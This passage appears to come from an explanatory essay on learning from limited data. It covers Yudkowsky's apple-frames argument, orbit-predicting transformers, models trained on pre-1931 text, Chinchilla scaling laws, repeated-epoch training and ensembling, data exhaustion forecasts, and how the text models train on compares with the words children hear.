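This answer is right, but the reasoner has no way to check it. A theory with an unknown starting position, starting velocity and constant acceleration fits any three positions exactly, even if they come from a cartoon that ignores physics. Only a fourth frame could contradict the theory, by showing a total fall other than 4.9 cm. If each position is accurate only to within half a millimetre, the acceleration could also be wrong by up to 18%.

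General relativity would change the result by a fraction of about $GM/rc^2$, or $7\times10^{-10}$, where $M$ and $r$ are the Earth's mass and radius, $G$ is the gravitational constant and $c$ is the speed of light. Over a fall of 2.2 cm, that is 15 trillionths of a metre, less than the radius of a hydrogen atom. Newton's law implies that gravity strengthens as the apple gets closer to the Earth, but this is almost as hard to detect, because the increase over this fall is only seven parts in a billion.

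### titotal's objections and the replies

titotal, a blogger with a doctorate in computational physics, argued at length in 2023 that the claim is wrong or at least misleading. The target was a stronger reading, on which three frames would make Newtonian gravity one of the most probable theories, and a frame of an apple plus a frame of grass would give general relativity a decent probability. titotal accepts that the passage might just mean that the AI would write the equations down while playing with mathematics. But a monkey at a typewriter could do that too, and what matters is whether the AI has learned something it could use.

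One objection is that early progress is misleading. The first image of a world rules out a huge number of possibilities, and two or three might be enough to infer solid objects in three dimensions. After that, the information gained from each new image falls quickly. For example, the twenty-first frame of a falling apple is almost completely predictable from the first twenty.

Falling apples also look like evidence against Newton, because his theory implies that two apples attract each other, but a webcam would show them falling side by side. For two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, the attraction is about three trillionths of a newton, whereas a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons. In ten seconds, each apple would move about a nanometre towards the other. (titotal's own figure is ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error.) To explain the fall by attraction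 between masses, the AI would have to suppose an invisible object some $10^{25}$ times heavier than anything in the picture. It would be simpler to suppose that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

This last point partly supports Yudkowsky. Einstein started toward general relativity from the observation that objects of different mass fall at the same rate, just as they would seem to in an accelerating spaceship. A reasoner that had watched many different things fall might well consider the idea that gravity is a feature of space and time. But it would need to see more than one apple, and Einstein also had special relativity, which came from the study of light and electricity.

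Several readers replied that titotal had treated Newton's theory as the default. They argued that the fall is consistent with both Newton's theory and Einstein's, so the choice between them depends on the prior, and Newton's may seem simpler only because people learn it first. This is a fair point about those two theories, but it gives no reason to prefer either to a rule of constant downward acceleration, which fits the frames equally well and is simpler than both.

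Other replies looked for evidence in the rest of the picture. A photograph records shadows, reflections and the coloured fringes that a lens produces. From these a reasoner might work out a theory of light, which could lead to special relativity and then to general relativity. This route is more plausible than starting from the apple's motion. But an ordinary webcam reduces the light at each point to three numbers, for red, green and blue, which is far too little to reconstruct a spectrum. The pictures of an apple and some grass that titotal used as examples also turned out to be computer-generated, by software that contained no general relativity.

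The most interesting reply is that somebody must have made the pictures. Most possible laws of physics probably don't produce apples, cameras or programmers, so the existence of even an artificial image is evidence about the laws. This is correct in principle, but to use the evidence, the reasoner would have to work out which laws lead to programmers, and that again requires simulating whole universes.

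Yudkowsky is still right that people overlook most of the information in what they see. Nobody can refute him by counting bits, because three uncompressed colour frames can easily hold several million bytes, and the equations of general relativity would probably fit in less than a thousand. But nearly all the bits in these frames are about the apple, the light and the camera. To measure the attraction between two objects in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish had to build an apparatus with heavy lead balls and a case to keep out draughts. An intelligent learner can reduce the number of observations it needs by choosing good ones, but it can't do that when all it has is a video of an apple.

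Besides the three grids, the people in the story have mathematics, computers and centuries of experience with the physics of their own world. Yudkowsky argues that mathematicians would have invented most of the tools anyway. That may be true, but his example doesn't show that a mind without any such background could do the same.

### A network that predicts orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran nearly the opposite experiment by giving an ordinary network an enormous amount of data. They simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 values and treated it as a token, which produced 20 billion tokens. They then trained a transformer, the standard type of network for language models, with 109 million parameters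 on 25 passes through this data.

The network became very good at predicting orbits in solar systems it had not seen. Its average squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position.

Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, using the rule that planets move in ellipses. Newton's laws explain the ellipses and apply to much else. To test whether the network had learned anything like Newton's laws, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further on a new task, predicting the force on a planet. They gave it a small share of the correct forces and checked its predictions for the rest. Force is a simple function of the masses and the distance, so a network that already represented these quantities should have learned the task easily.

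The network did badly. The researchers used a formula-searching program to fit a law to the network's predictions for each of five samples of solar systems. They got five different laws, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass.

The odd formulas don't mean much individually, since sines and cosines were among the few building blocks the search could use. The control is better evidence. It received the true masses, positions and velocities, and predicted the force from the two most similar cases in its training data. The same search recovered Newton's law from these predictions all five times. So a method that just looks up similar cases did better, when given the right variables, than a large network that had to find the variables for itself.

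A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, for the same reason that light and heavy apples fall at the same rate, so the orbits might not have taught the network a planet's mass. Vafa and colleagues largely addressed this problem by giving the network two correct force values from each test orbit. The masses stay the same throughout an orbit, so the network only had to work out the effect of distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

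They ran a smaller test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions from each of five simulated solar systems, along with the force at ten of those positions, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor, although Newton's law surely appeared many times in all three models' training data. A model can learn a law in training and still fail to identify a problem where it applies. Current models are much stronger, so this result may no longer hold.

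### Giving the network better assumptions

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the tokens. The network starts with a random representation of each of the 7,000 values, so it has to learn from examples which values are close together. Vafa's network had learned this only roughly. In a simplified version of the problem, Liu and colleagues found that doubling the number of possible values required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good result.

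They avoided this by feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up as the network predicted further ahead from its own output, and simulated planets flew off to infinity or fell into the sun. Adding random noise to the inputs during training taught the network to correct such errors.

But the network still learned something closer to Kepler than to Newton. When it could use the last 100 positions, the researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse off its internal activity almost perfectly, and the force less accurately. When they limited it to the last two positions, this reversed. The formula for the apple's acceleration suggests why. Rearranged, and with $r_t$ as the planet's position at step $t$, it gives the next position:

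$$r_{t+1}\approx 2r_t-r_{t-1}+a\,\Delta t^2$$

A network that receives only the last two positions has everything on the right-hand side except the acceleration $a$. To predict well, it has to calculate $a$ from where the planet is, and Newton's law of gravity is the rule for doing that. (All the suns in this experiment had the same mass, so the position was enough.)

This result is better evidence about priors than about data. The researchers chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's equations need no more. The network with the longer memory predicted orbits more accurately, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise, so training on prediction alone did not favor Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that did recover the law of gravity, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

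Liu and colleagues say that fitting ellipses effectively amounts to memorizing the training data. That seems too harsh. A network that can fit an ellipse to a new planet's path and then extend the path is following a general rule, although the rule covers much less than Newton's. Liu and colleagues suspect that only the Newtonian network would work in situations very different from its training data, which is plausible but still a conjecture.

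### Models trained only on old text

Einstein had much more to work with than a record of orbits. A fairer test would give a model everything physicists could read at the time, and nothing later. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) repeat the question in *Introducing talkie* but do not report trying to answer it. Their model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. That cutoff is too late to test for relativity, but it would allow tests on later inventions, such as the theoretical computer Alan Turing described in 1936.

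They tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text could learn to program. The prompt contained some functions in Python, a modern programming language, and the model had 100 attempts at writing each new one. It succeeded on a few, all of them simple one-line functions or small changes to an example. In one case, talkie saw a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote a function to decode it by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Models trained on the web did far better, though the models trained on older text improved slowly as they got larger.

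This is modest evidence against the view that a prompt can only retrieve a program stored during pretraining, because nobody had written any Python before 1931. But people had been using shift ciphers for two thousand years by then, so the model may have matched the new notation to an old idea.

These models are probably still too weak for us to learn much from a failure. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. It scored 27.9% on the harder part of a multiple-choice test of school science, where guessing would score about 25%. A smaller modern model scored 51.6%. We would not expect a student who scored 27.9% to discover general relativity, even after reading a lot of physics.

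Part of the weakness comes from the many mistakes software makes when it transcribes old print. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same compute, training on raw transcriptions gave only 30% of the performance of training on human-transcribed text. They estimate they could eventually collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

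A success would be hard to interpret too, because later knowledge gets into the training text through misdated documents, modern introductions and footnotes. Despite its cutoff, talkie has some knowledge of the Second World War and the division of Germany. The problem also affects the GPT-1900 series, which includes models intended for physics. The model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* reports that the standard base model was trained on some text from after 1900, and describes a separate version without it. Another card, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, describes further training on physics texts from before 1905. By then Max Planck had introduced energy quanta and Hendrik Lorentz had published the transformations that special relativity uses, so a model that produced either idea might only be repeating its training text.

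Modern knowledge can also enter a model during posttraining. Levine and colleagues used a modern Claude model to judge talkie's answers, and an earlier version of talkie wrote in the style of internet lists after this stage. Luo and colleagues took more care, building their model's example answers almost entirely from words in the historical passages. In a test of discovery, a judge already trained on the right answer would be a serious problem. Each pass-or-fail verdict can carry up to one bit of information, so 10,000 verdicts could give the model more than a kilobyte of hints about the theory it was meant to discover.

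## How far model size and computation can replace data

Solomonoff's ideal reasoner needs little data partly because it has unlimited computing power. Developers can't match that, but they can use more compute on the same text by making the network larger or by training on the text several times. Experiments with small models now show roughly how much data this saves.

### The Chinchilla law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters and training tokens. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of model size, dataset size and compute, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. They also found that larger models need less data to reach the same loss, and they recommended training very large models on a fairly modest amount of text.

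Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, revised this advice after training over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using ten times more compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same amount of compute as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

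They summarized their results in the formula

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are fitted constants. $E$ is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, since nobody can always guess the next word. $A/N^\alpha$ is the extra loss from having a finite network, even a perfectly trained one. $B/D^\beta$ is the extra loss from limited training, which covers both the limited sample of text and the limited number of updates to the parameters. The formula doesn't reveal whether a model generalizes or memorizes, since a pure memorizer can also produce a power law.

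Hoffmann's team published the wrong constants for its formula. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a chart and refitted the formula. Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them, which made the fitting software stop too early.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
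|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| $A$ | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| $\alpha$ | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| $B$ | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| $\beta$ | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

The original constants imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained on 20. The corrected constants imply about 20, in line with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods. The corrected values are still uncertain, and the standard error of $B$ is more than half of $B$. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes a separate reconstruction of the data, which gave a similarly wide margin of error and did not change the advice to grow model size and training data in equal proportion.

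With the corrected constants, the predicted loss for Chinchilla is 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974. An infinitely large network trained on the same text would lower the loss by only 0.082.

### What unlimited parameters would save

Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so a fixed budget fixes the product of $N$ and $D$. Suppose a developer makes the model 1% larger and uses 1% less text. The term $A/N^\alpha$ shrinks by about $\alpha$ percent and the term $B/D^\beta$ grows by about $\beta$ percent. At the best split these changes cancel out:

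$$\alpha\frac{A}{N^\alpha}=\beta\frac{B}{D^\beta}$$

The two terms then add up to $(1+\beta/\alpha)\,B/D^\beta$. With unlimited parameters the first term disappears, and a smaller amount of text $D'$ gives the same loss if

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\beta}}=\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^\beta},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{D}{D'}=\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The data saving is a factor of 8.5 with the original constants and 7.1 with the corrected ones. It doesn't depend on $A$, $B$ or the compute budget, so it is the same at any scale. An infinitely large network would need about 200 billion tokens to match Chinchilla, which used 1.4 trillion.

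Most of the saving in text comes from the first tenfold increase in model size. With the corrected constants, a model ten times larger than the compute-optimal one needs 3.5 times less text to reach the same loss, and a model a hundred times larger needs 5.3 times less. The larger model takes 19 times as much compute to train as the compute-optimal one and a hundred times as much to run.

A factor of seven is tiny compared with the gap Dwarkesh describes between how much text a model trains on and how many words a child encounters. If the formula held for every way of training a network, model size could not explain that gap.

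But Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula only to training runs in which the model saw each token once. $D$ was therefore a measure of both new text and training updates, and the formula can't separate the loss due to too little text from the loss due to too little training. A developer can add updates without adding text by training on the same text again.

Letting $N$ go to infinity also takes the formula far outside the experiments, to models with almost no tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fits such models worst. They left out five runs with very few tokens per parameter, whose losses were up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) identified another problem in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. Because the formula adds its terms, it predicts that a shortage of text raises every model's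 loss by the same amount, whatever the model's size. When they trained models on multiple passes over limited text, the increase was greater for larger models.

So seven is probably too optimistic for an ordinary training recipe, which wouldn't get the full benefit of a huge network. A better recipe could exceed seven, because its constants can be different.

### Training on the same text again

An epoch is one full pass of training over a dataset. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four epochs were nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text. They described the declining value of repetition with a formula for effective data, which Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, also used:

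$$D_{\text{eff}}=U+U\,r^*\left(1-e^{-(R-1)/r^*}\right)$$

Here $U$ is the number of unique tokens, $R$ is the number of epochs, and $r^*$ sets how quickly repeats lose value. Wu and colleagues estimated $r^*$ at 4.4 for ordinary networks, so even endless repetition would be worth at most 5.4 times the original text. When they held half of the parameters at zero during training and kept changing which half, $r^*$ rose to about 6.9.

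Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly. They trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters on varying amounts of fresh web text, then trained models of the same sizes for up to 16 epochs on smaller amounts. For each repeated run, they found the amount of fresh text $U_{\text{eq}}$ that gave the same loss. The average value of a repeated token is then

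$$\eta=\frac{U_{\text{eq}}-U}{(R-1)\,U}$$

which is 1 if repeats are as good as fresh text and 0 if they are worthless. For the second epoch, $\eta$ was between 0.87 and 1.02. It fell to one half after about

$$R_c\approx 2.7\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{0.24}$$

epochs, where $D$ includes the repeats. This is about 5.5 epochs for a model with 20 training tokens per parameter and 10.6 for one with 300. With each repeat worth half a fresh token on average, those runs do the work of 3.3 and 5.8 times the unique text.

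After that, repetition can do harm. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare ended with a higher loss than a single epoch on the same text. The formula for effective data can't represent this. These models had overfitted, meaning they had learned peculiarities of their training text that don't help with new text. The extra loss, compared with training on fresh text, grew roughly in proportion to $(R-1)N/U$, so larger models and more epochs both made it worse. For 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong predict the lowest loss from a model with 164 million parameters after 5.3 epochs. They predict that more compute would raise the loss, however a developer divides it between size and epochs.

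Repetition works better when only part of the text repeats. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) mixed small amounts of German with plenty of English and found that models could reuse the German 15 to 20 times before their German got worse. The fresh English seems to limit overfitting. Developers already use this effect. According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a model may see the best documents up to 30 times during pretraining and poorer ones only once. This makes good use of scarce text, but the model still needs a lot of other text.

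### Keeping a large model from overfitting

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could be with limited text and unlimited compute. They used 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary settings, training for too many epochs raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

The remedy was an old technique called weight decay, which shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each training update. A parameter stays large only if the training text keeps pushing it away from zero. A pattern that appears in thousands of passages pushes much harder than an oddity found in only one, so weight decay mostly suppresses the oddities. Methods like this that discourage overfitting are called regularization. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed over 30 times more weight decay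 than developers normally use. With this change, larger models were always better, and their loss seemed to approach 3.43 as they grew, compared with 3.75 for the best ordinary recipe.

To express this gain as an amount of data, they also trained the ordinary recipe on 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) gives the resulting curve as

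$$L=\frac{1.30}{D^{0.23}}+1.89$$

with $D$ in billions of tokens. The ordinary recipe would need 2.29 times more text to reach 3.43. The curve is so flat that small improvements in loss correspond to large amounts of text. Halving the part of the loss above 1.89 would take about 20 times more data.

Xu and colleagues got a similar effect by adding a second training task, in which the model predicts each next token with some of the earlier tokens randomly removed. This makes it harder for the model to succeed by recognizing a particular passage. In training that already used strong weight decay, adding the task helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

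Min (2026) found in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* that batch size also affects how many times data can usefully be repeated. A batch is the group of examples a model processes before each update, and smaller batches make the updates noisier, which seems to discourage overfitting. For a model with 153 million parameters trained on a billion unique tokens, choosing the best batch size raised the useful number of epochs from 40 to 112. Packing the documents into new sequences for each epoch, along with changes to how the model represents tokens, raised it to 240. Chai and Xiong had found that a model of about this size did best after 15 epochs on a fixed corpus. The point at which repetition stops helping therefore depends heavily on the training recipe.

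### Averaging several models

Kim and colleagues got their largest gain from ensembling. They trained several networks on the same text, each with different random starting parameters and a different order of examples, and averaged their predictions.

Suppose one model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.02. Their losses on this token are 0.69 and 3.91, an average of 2.30. Pooling the predictions by averaging the two probabilities gives the token 0.26, for a loss of 1.35. (Kim and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the probabilities instead, but the principle is the same.) Pooling never gives a higher loss than the average of the models' losses, and it gives a lower one whenever the models assign the correct token different probabilities. It doesn't help if all the models make the same mistakes.

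One explanation for the disagreement is that text often contains several clues to the next word. A single network tends to rely on the first clue that works, while networks with different starting points find different ones. This may also be why the ensemble worked best when its members were slightly overfitted. Training them for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay made each member worse but improved the ensemble.

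An ensemble of three networks with 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than the projected limit for a single network of any size. One reason, according to Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, is that making one network larger speeds up overfitting, while adding networks to an ensemble usually reduces it. On 100 million tokens, an earlier recipe with fixed settings reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at $10^{19}$ operations and then got worse with more compute. Baron and colleagues adjusted the settings for each model size and divided the compute among several networks, reaching a loss of 3.27 with the same compute and below 3.20 with ten times as much.

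Kim and colleagues extrapolate a loss of 3.17 for an ensemble of unlimited networks of unlimited size. The ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times more text to match it. The best ensemble they trained, with five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched the ordinary recipe with 3.75 times more text. The ordinary recipe was a strong baseline because it also had no limit on compute and used the best model size and number of epochs for each amount of text.

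A single model can keep most of an ensemble's improvement. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight networks generate text, then trained a new network on both this text and the original. The new network was an eighth of the ensemble's size and kept 83% of the improvement. A network trained in the same way on the output of a single network of the same size also did better than the network that generated the text. Neither new network was trained on any additional human text, so ordinary training had not extracted all the useful information from the original 200 million tokens.

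They also trained an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight of these models, trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. They report this as a 17.5-fold reduction in data, but the comparison is uneven because part of the gain came from smaller batches, which were not used to train the single model.

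### Slowrun and q0

Slowrun is a competition set up by the research group Q Labs. Entrants train models on 100 million tokens of web text with no limit on compute or time, and the lowest loss on held-out text wins. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) report a 12.9-fold gain in data efficiency, the largest so far.

Their method, also called q0, builds a large ensemble without training every member from scratch. It repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate, the size of each update. When the rate is low, the network settles into a good set of parameters and the software saves a copy. When the rate rises again, the network moves away from those parameters, so the next copy is different. Each new copy also learns to match the probabilities that the previous copy gave to every possible token, which provide more information than the correct token alone. A short final step uses a little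 held-out text to set each copy's weight in the ensemble. Copies that are mediocre alone but correct the errors of the others often get more weight.

Mandal and colleagues took the idea from Solomonoff induction. Their ensemble is a very rough version of it that uses at most a few hundred similar networks instead of every possible program.

The 12.9 figure depends on an unusually weak baseline. Slowrun converts losses into amounts of text using small models from nanochat, an open-source project. With 100 million tokens, the best of these has a loss of 4.73. Mandal and colleagues' network has 1.8 billion parameters and a more elaborate design, and it reached 3.80 after one epoch of ordinary training and 3.37 after four. On the Slowrun scale, these results already count as 2.3-fold and 4-fold savings. An ensemble of eight ordinary networks, trained for 256 epochs in total, scored about 10.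 With the same number of epochs, q0 scored 12, and it needed 960 to reach 12.9.

So q0 needed about a third as much data as four ordinary epochs would, which is close to the saving Kim and colleagues achieved against their stricter standard. It also used far more computation, processing 96 billion tokens in 960 epochs, about 75 times as many as the nanochat curve gives for the same loss. The resulting model is still weak, and answered only 49% of a set of easy school science questions correctly.

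### From millions of tokens to trillions

Kim and colleagues tested their methods on up to 1.6 billion tokens, whereas Olmo 3 was trained on almost 6 trillion. They expect the saving to stay about the same as the amount of text grows, because the fitted curves for their recipes fall at nearly the same rate. This is a reasonable guess, but it extrapolates from a curve fitted to four points to more than 3,000 times as much text.

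Even if the saving in text persists, training may take too long to be practical. Small batches leave less work to split among chips, and each update has to wait for the one before. Min estimates that a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion unique tokens, would need over 20 years to get close to its lowest loss. Larger batches would shorten training but give up some of that saving. This estimate is also an extrapolation, from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

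These experiments still rule out the simple claim that a model's loss depends only on how much text it was trained on. They also give little support to the idea that compute alone can make up for a severe shortage of text. Compared with a well-tuned baseline, the best methods have so far reduced the text needed when training from scratch by a factor of about four.

### When public text runs out

Replacing data with larger models and more computation matters to developers because the supply of human text grows slowly. Kim and colleagues estimate that web text grows by 3% a year, while pretraining compute quadruples each year.

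*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It gives an 80% chance that developers will start using all of it between 2026 and 2032. The date depends partly on how large developers make their models. A smaller model trained on more text costs less to run, so developers often use far more than the compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter. At five times that ratio, the text would run out by 2027.

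An earlier forecast, from 2022, was that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Villalobos and colleagues revised it for two reasons. Carefully filtered web pages proved at least as good as books and scientific papers, which made the estimated supply five times larger. Researchers also found that models can train on the same text several times, which increased the estimate by another factor of two to five.

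The forecast period has begun, and the *AI Index Report 2026* still cites the range of 2026 to 2032, according to Data Stewards. *Continually self-improving AI* says leading developers already have more compute than they can use on unique, high-quality web text. Such text is only part of all usable text, and Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens are about 2% of the estimated supply. But if Dwarkesh is right that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, the largest datasets may be approaching the limit. Most leading developers don't publish their token counts, so outsiders can't easily check.

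Villalobos and colleagues expected progress to continue for a while after the text runs out, because developers could keep making models larger. This could be worth up to 100 times more compute before the gains level off, though the Chinchilla law gives about 50 times for unlimited parameters. After that, they thought, progress would require synthetic text, other kinds of data or more efficient learning.

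More efficient learning of the kind that Kim and colleagues studied would only briefly delay a shortage of training text. If compute quadruples every year, and the text a model needs grows with the square root of compute, the need for text doubles every year. Even if the full 5.17-fold saving held for the largest models, it would postpone the shortage by less than two and a half years.

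## How much data people and machines need to learn the same things

The best methods for training on limited text have cut the amount a model needs by a factor of about four. People seem to need tens of thousands of times less text than a leading model. In June 2026, Dwarkesh argued that none of the usual explanations accounts for a gap that large.

He assumes that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that comes to 210 million words by age 18, or roughly 200 million tokens. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, 50,000 to a million times as much. Physical skills seem to show a similar gap. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and people can learn to operate a robot arm by remote control within hours, but millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough to teach robots complex, open-ended work.

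Research on children gives similar totals. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) uses an upper bound of a million words a month from the people around a child, or 60 million by the age of five. Someone who reads a lot might reach 400 million by the age of 20. Children in homes with little talk may hear only a tenth as much, about 6 million words by the age of five, and can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. According to *Brains over Bots* (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, 2025), a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years.

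These figures compare what each learner received, which may be much more than it needed for any particular skill. A leading model's training text covers law, organic chemistry and dozens of languages, and no adult knows all of that. Models are also far better than people at predicting the next token, the task they are pretrained on. A better comparison would test something both can learn, such as basic English grammar, with a model trained on only as many words as a child encounters.

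### Models trained on a child's share of words

In BabyLM, a research competition that began in 2023, entrants train models on 10 million or 100 million words. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) equates 10 million words with what a child hears in the first two to five years, and 100 million with what a child hears by the age of 12. One of the tests, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences, and a model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Arranging the training text from easy to hard, as a school curriculum would, has brought little improvement. The fourth edition has a multilingual track, with 100 million words for some languages and 10 million or one million for others.

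The word limit makes the models look more data-efficient than they are, because entrants can train on the same text repeatedly. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) found that most such models make between 3 and 10 passes through their data. A model that makes ten passes through 100 million words processes a billion words in total, whereas a child hears each conversation once. Much of the text is also unlike anything a toddler hears.

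In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained GPT-2, a 2019 design with 124 million parameters, only on transcripts of speech from the homes of 20 families with children between 6 and 36 months old. On a grammar test where guessing scores 50%, models trained on a single family's speech averaged 55%, and a model trained on all 20 families scored 67%. On a test of everyday knowledge about objects, places and people, every model scored about 50%. A newer design that had done well in BabyLM gave almost the same results.

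The 20 families together supplied only 2.8 million tokens, less than three months of speech at Frank's upper bound, so the models were trained on much less language than a two-year-old has heard. Feng and colleagues also trained models on up to 200 million tokens of simple dialogues that GPT-4 had written, and scores on all the tests rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of tokens. They suggest that the artificial dialogues cover a wider range of subjects than talk at home. Parents rarely mention, for example, that cups fall off tables, which a child learns by watching.

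In August 2026, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) drew wider attention to the subject. The article retells interviews from *MIT Technology Review*, although its headline sounds like the result of a new experiment. The main interview is with Frank, who says toddlers start producing sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words. "If you train GPT-2 on 30 million words, you get a nonsense generator," he adds. The closest experiment, which he ran with Feng and Tan, supports the milder claim that GPT-2 picks up some grammar from what children hear but no measurable knowledge of the world. The experiment doesn't show how well the best current training recipe would do with 30 million words.

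### Learning words from sound

Children also have to discover words in a stream of sound. Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, recorded family homes for 12 to 14 hours a day over most of a child's first 1,000 days. For each of eight children, they then trained a separate network on the 6 to 27 million words spoken around that child. Each network started with random parameters and received the speech in the order the child had heard it. One part of the network learned to sort the sound into 512 kinds of short unit, and another learned to predict the next unit.

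The networks learned units that corresponded to 36 to 38 of the 39 English speech sounds analyzed. One child, called Coral in the study, heard about 10 million words a year. By the equivalent of 24 months, Coral's network had learned nearly all 649 words on a standard checklist, at about the same pace as Coral. When trained on 30% of each day's speech, it learned only 80 of them.

This is good evidence that a child's surroundings contain enough information to find the sounds and words of English without any built-in knowledge of language, but weaker evidence that the networks learn like children. A network counted as having "learned" a word once it had confidently predicted the word's sounds at least 15 times, which didn't require it to connect the word to a meaning. Raviv and colleagues removed the background noise by transcribing the recordings and having software read the transcripts aloud.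 The learning curves match closely partly because the researchers used each child's vocabulary record to choose the timing of that child's network.

A single pass through the recordings taught Coral's network very little. It needed about 25 to 30 exposures a day, most of them replays of speech from earlier days. The researchers compare these replays to the brain's replay of memories during sleep. But 24 replays of eight hours of speech take 192 hours, so a toddler who sleeps 12 hours a day would have to replay it all night at 16 times its original speed.

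An earlier experiment added sight by training a model on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera on one child's head, Scientific American reported in 2024. The model identified objects correctly 62% of the time, according to Popular Science's *How a baby with a headcam taught AI to learn words*. So at least some word meanings can be learned from a small amount of one child's experience.

### What people already know

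An opposing essay from 2026 attributes most of the gap to unfair comparisons. People come with an evolved brain and years of experience, while the networks start with random parameters. On this view, ordinary research can close most of the remaining gap, usually by using more computation on each example.

Dwarkesh replies to the argument about evolution that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. It has about three billion letters, of which only 1% to 2% code for proteins. Each letter is one of four, so the whole genome contains at most six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. (Dwarkesh's figure of three gigabytes uses a full byte for each letter.) The parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. He thinks evolution found good settings and goals for the learning process, and that each person still has to learn the equivalent of the parameters.

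This is a convincing argument against detailed inherited knowledge, but a prior can save a lot of data without taking up much space. In the earlier example from learning theory, a learner needed 38 times fewer examples because it considered only cut-off points along a line, a restriction that takes one sentence to state. The genome has room for many such restrictions, and nobody knows how many it contains.

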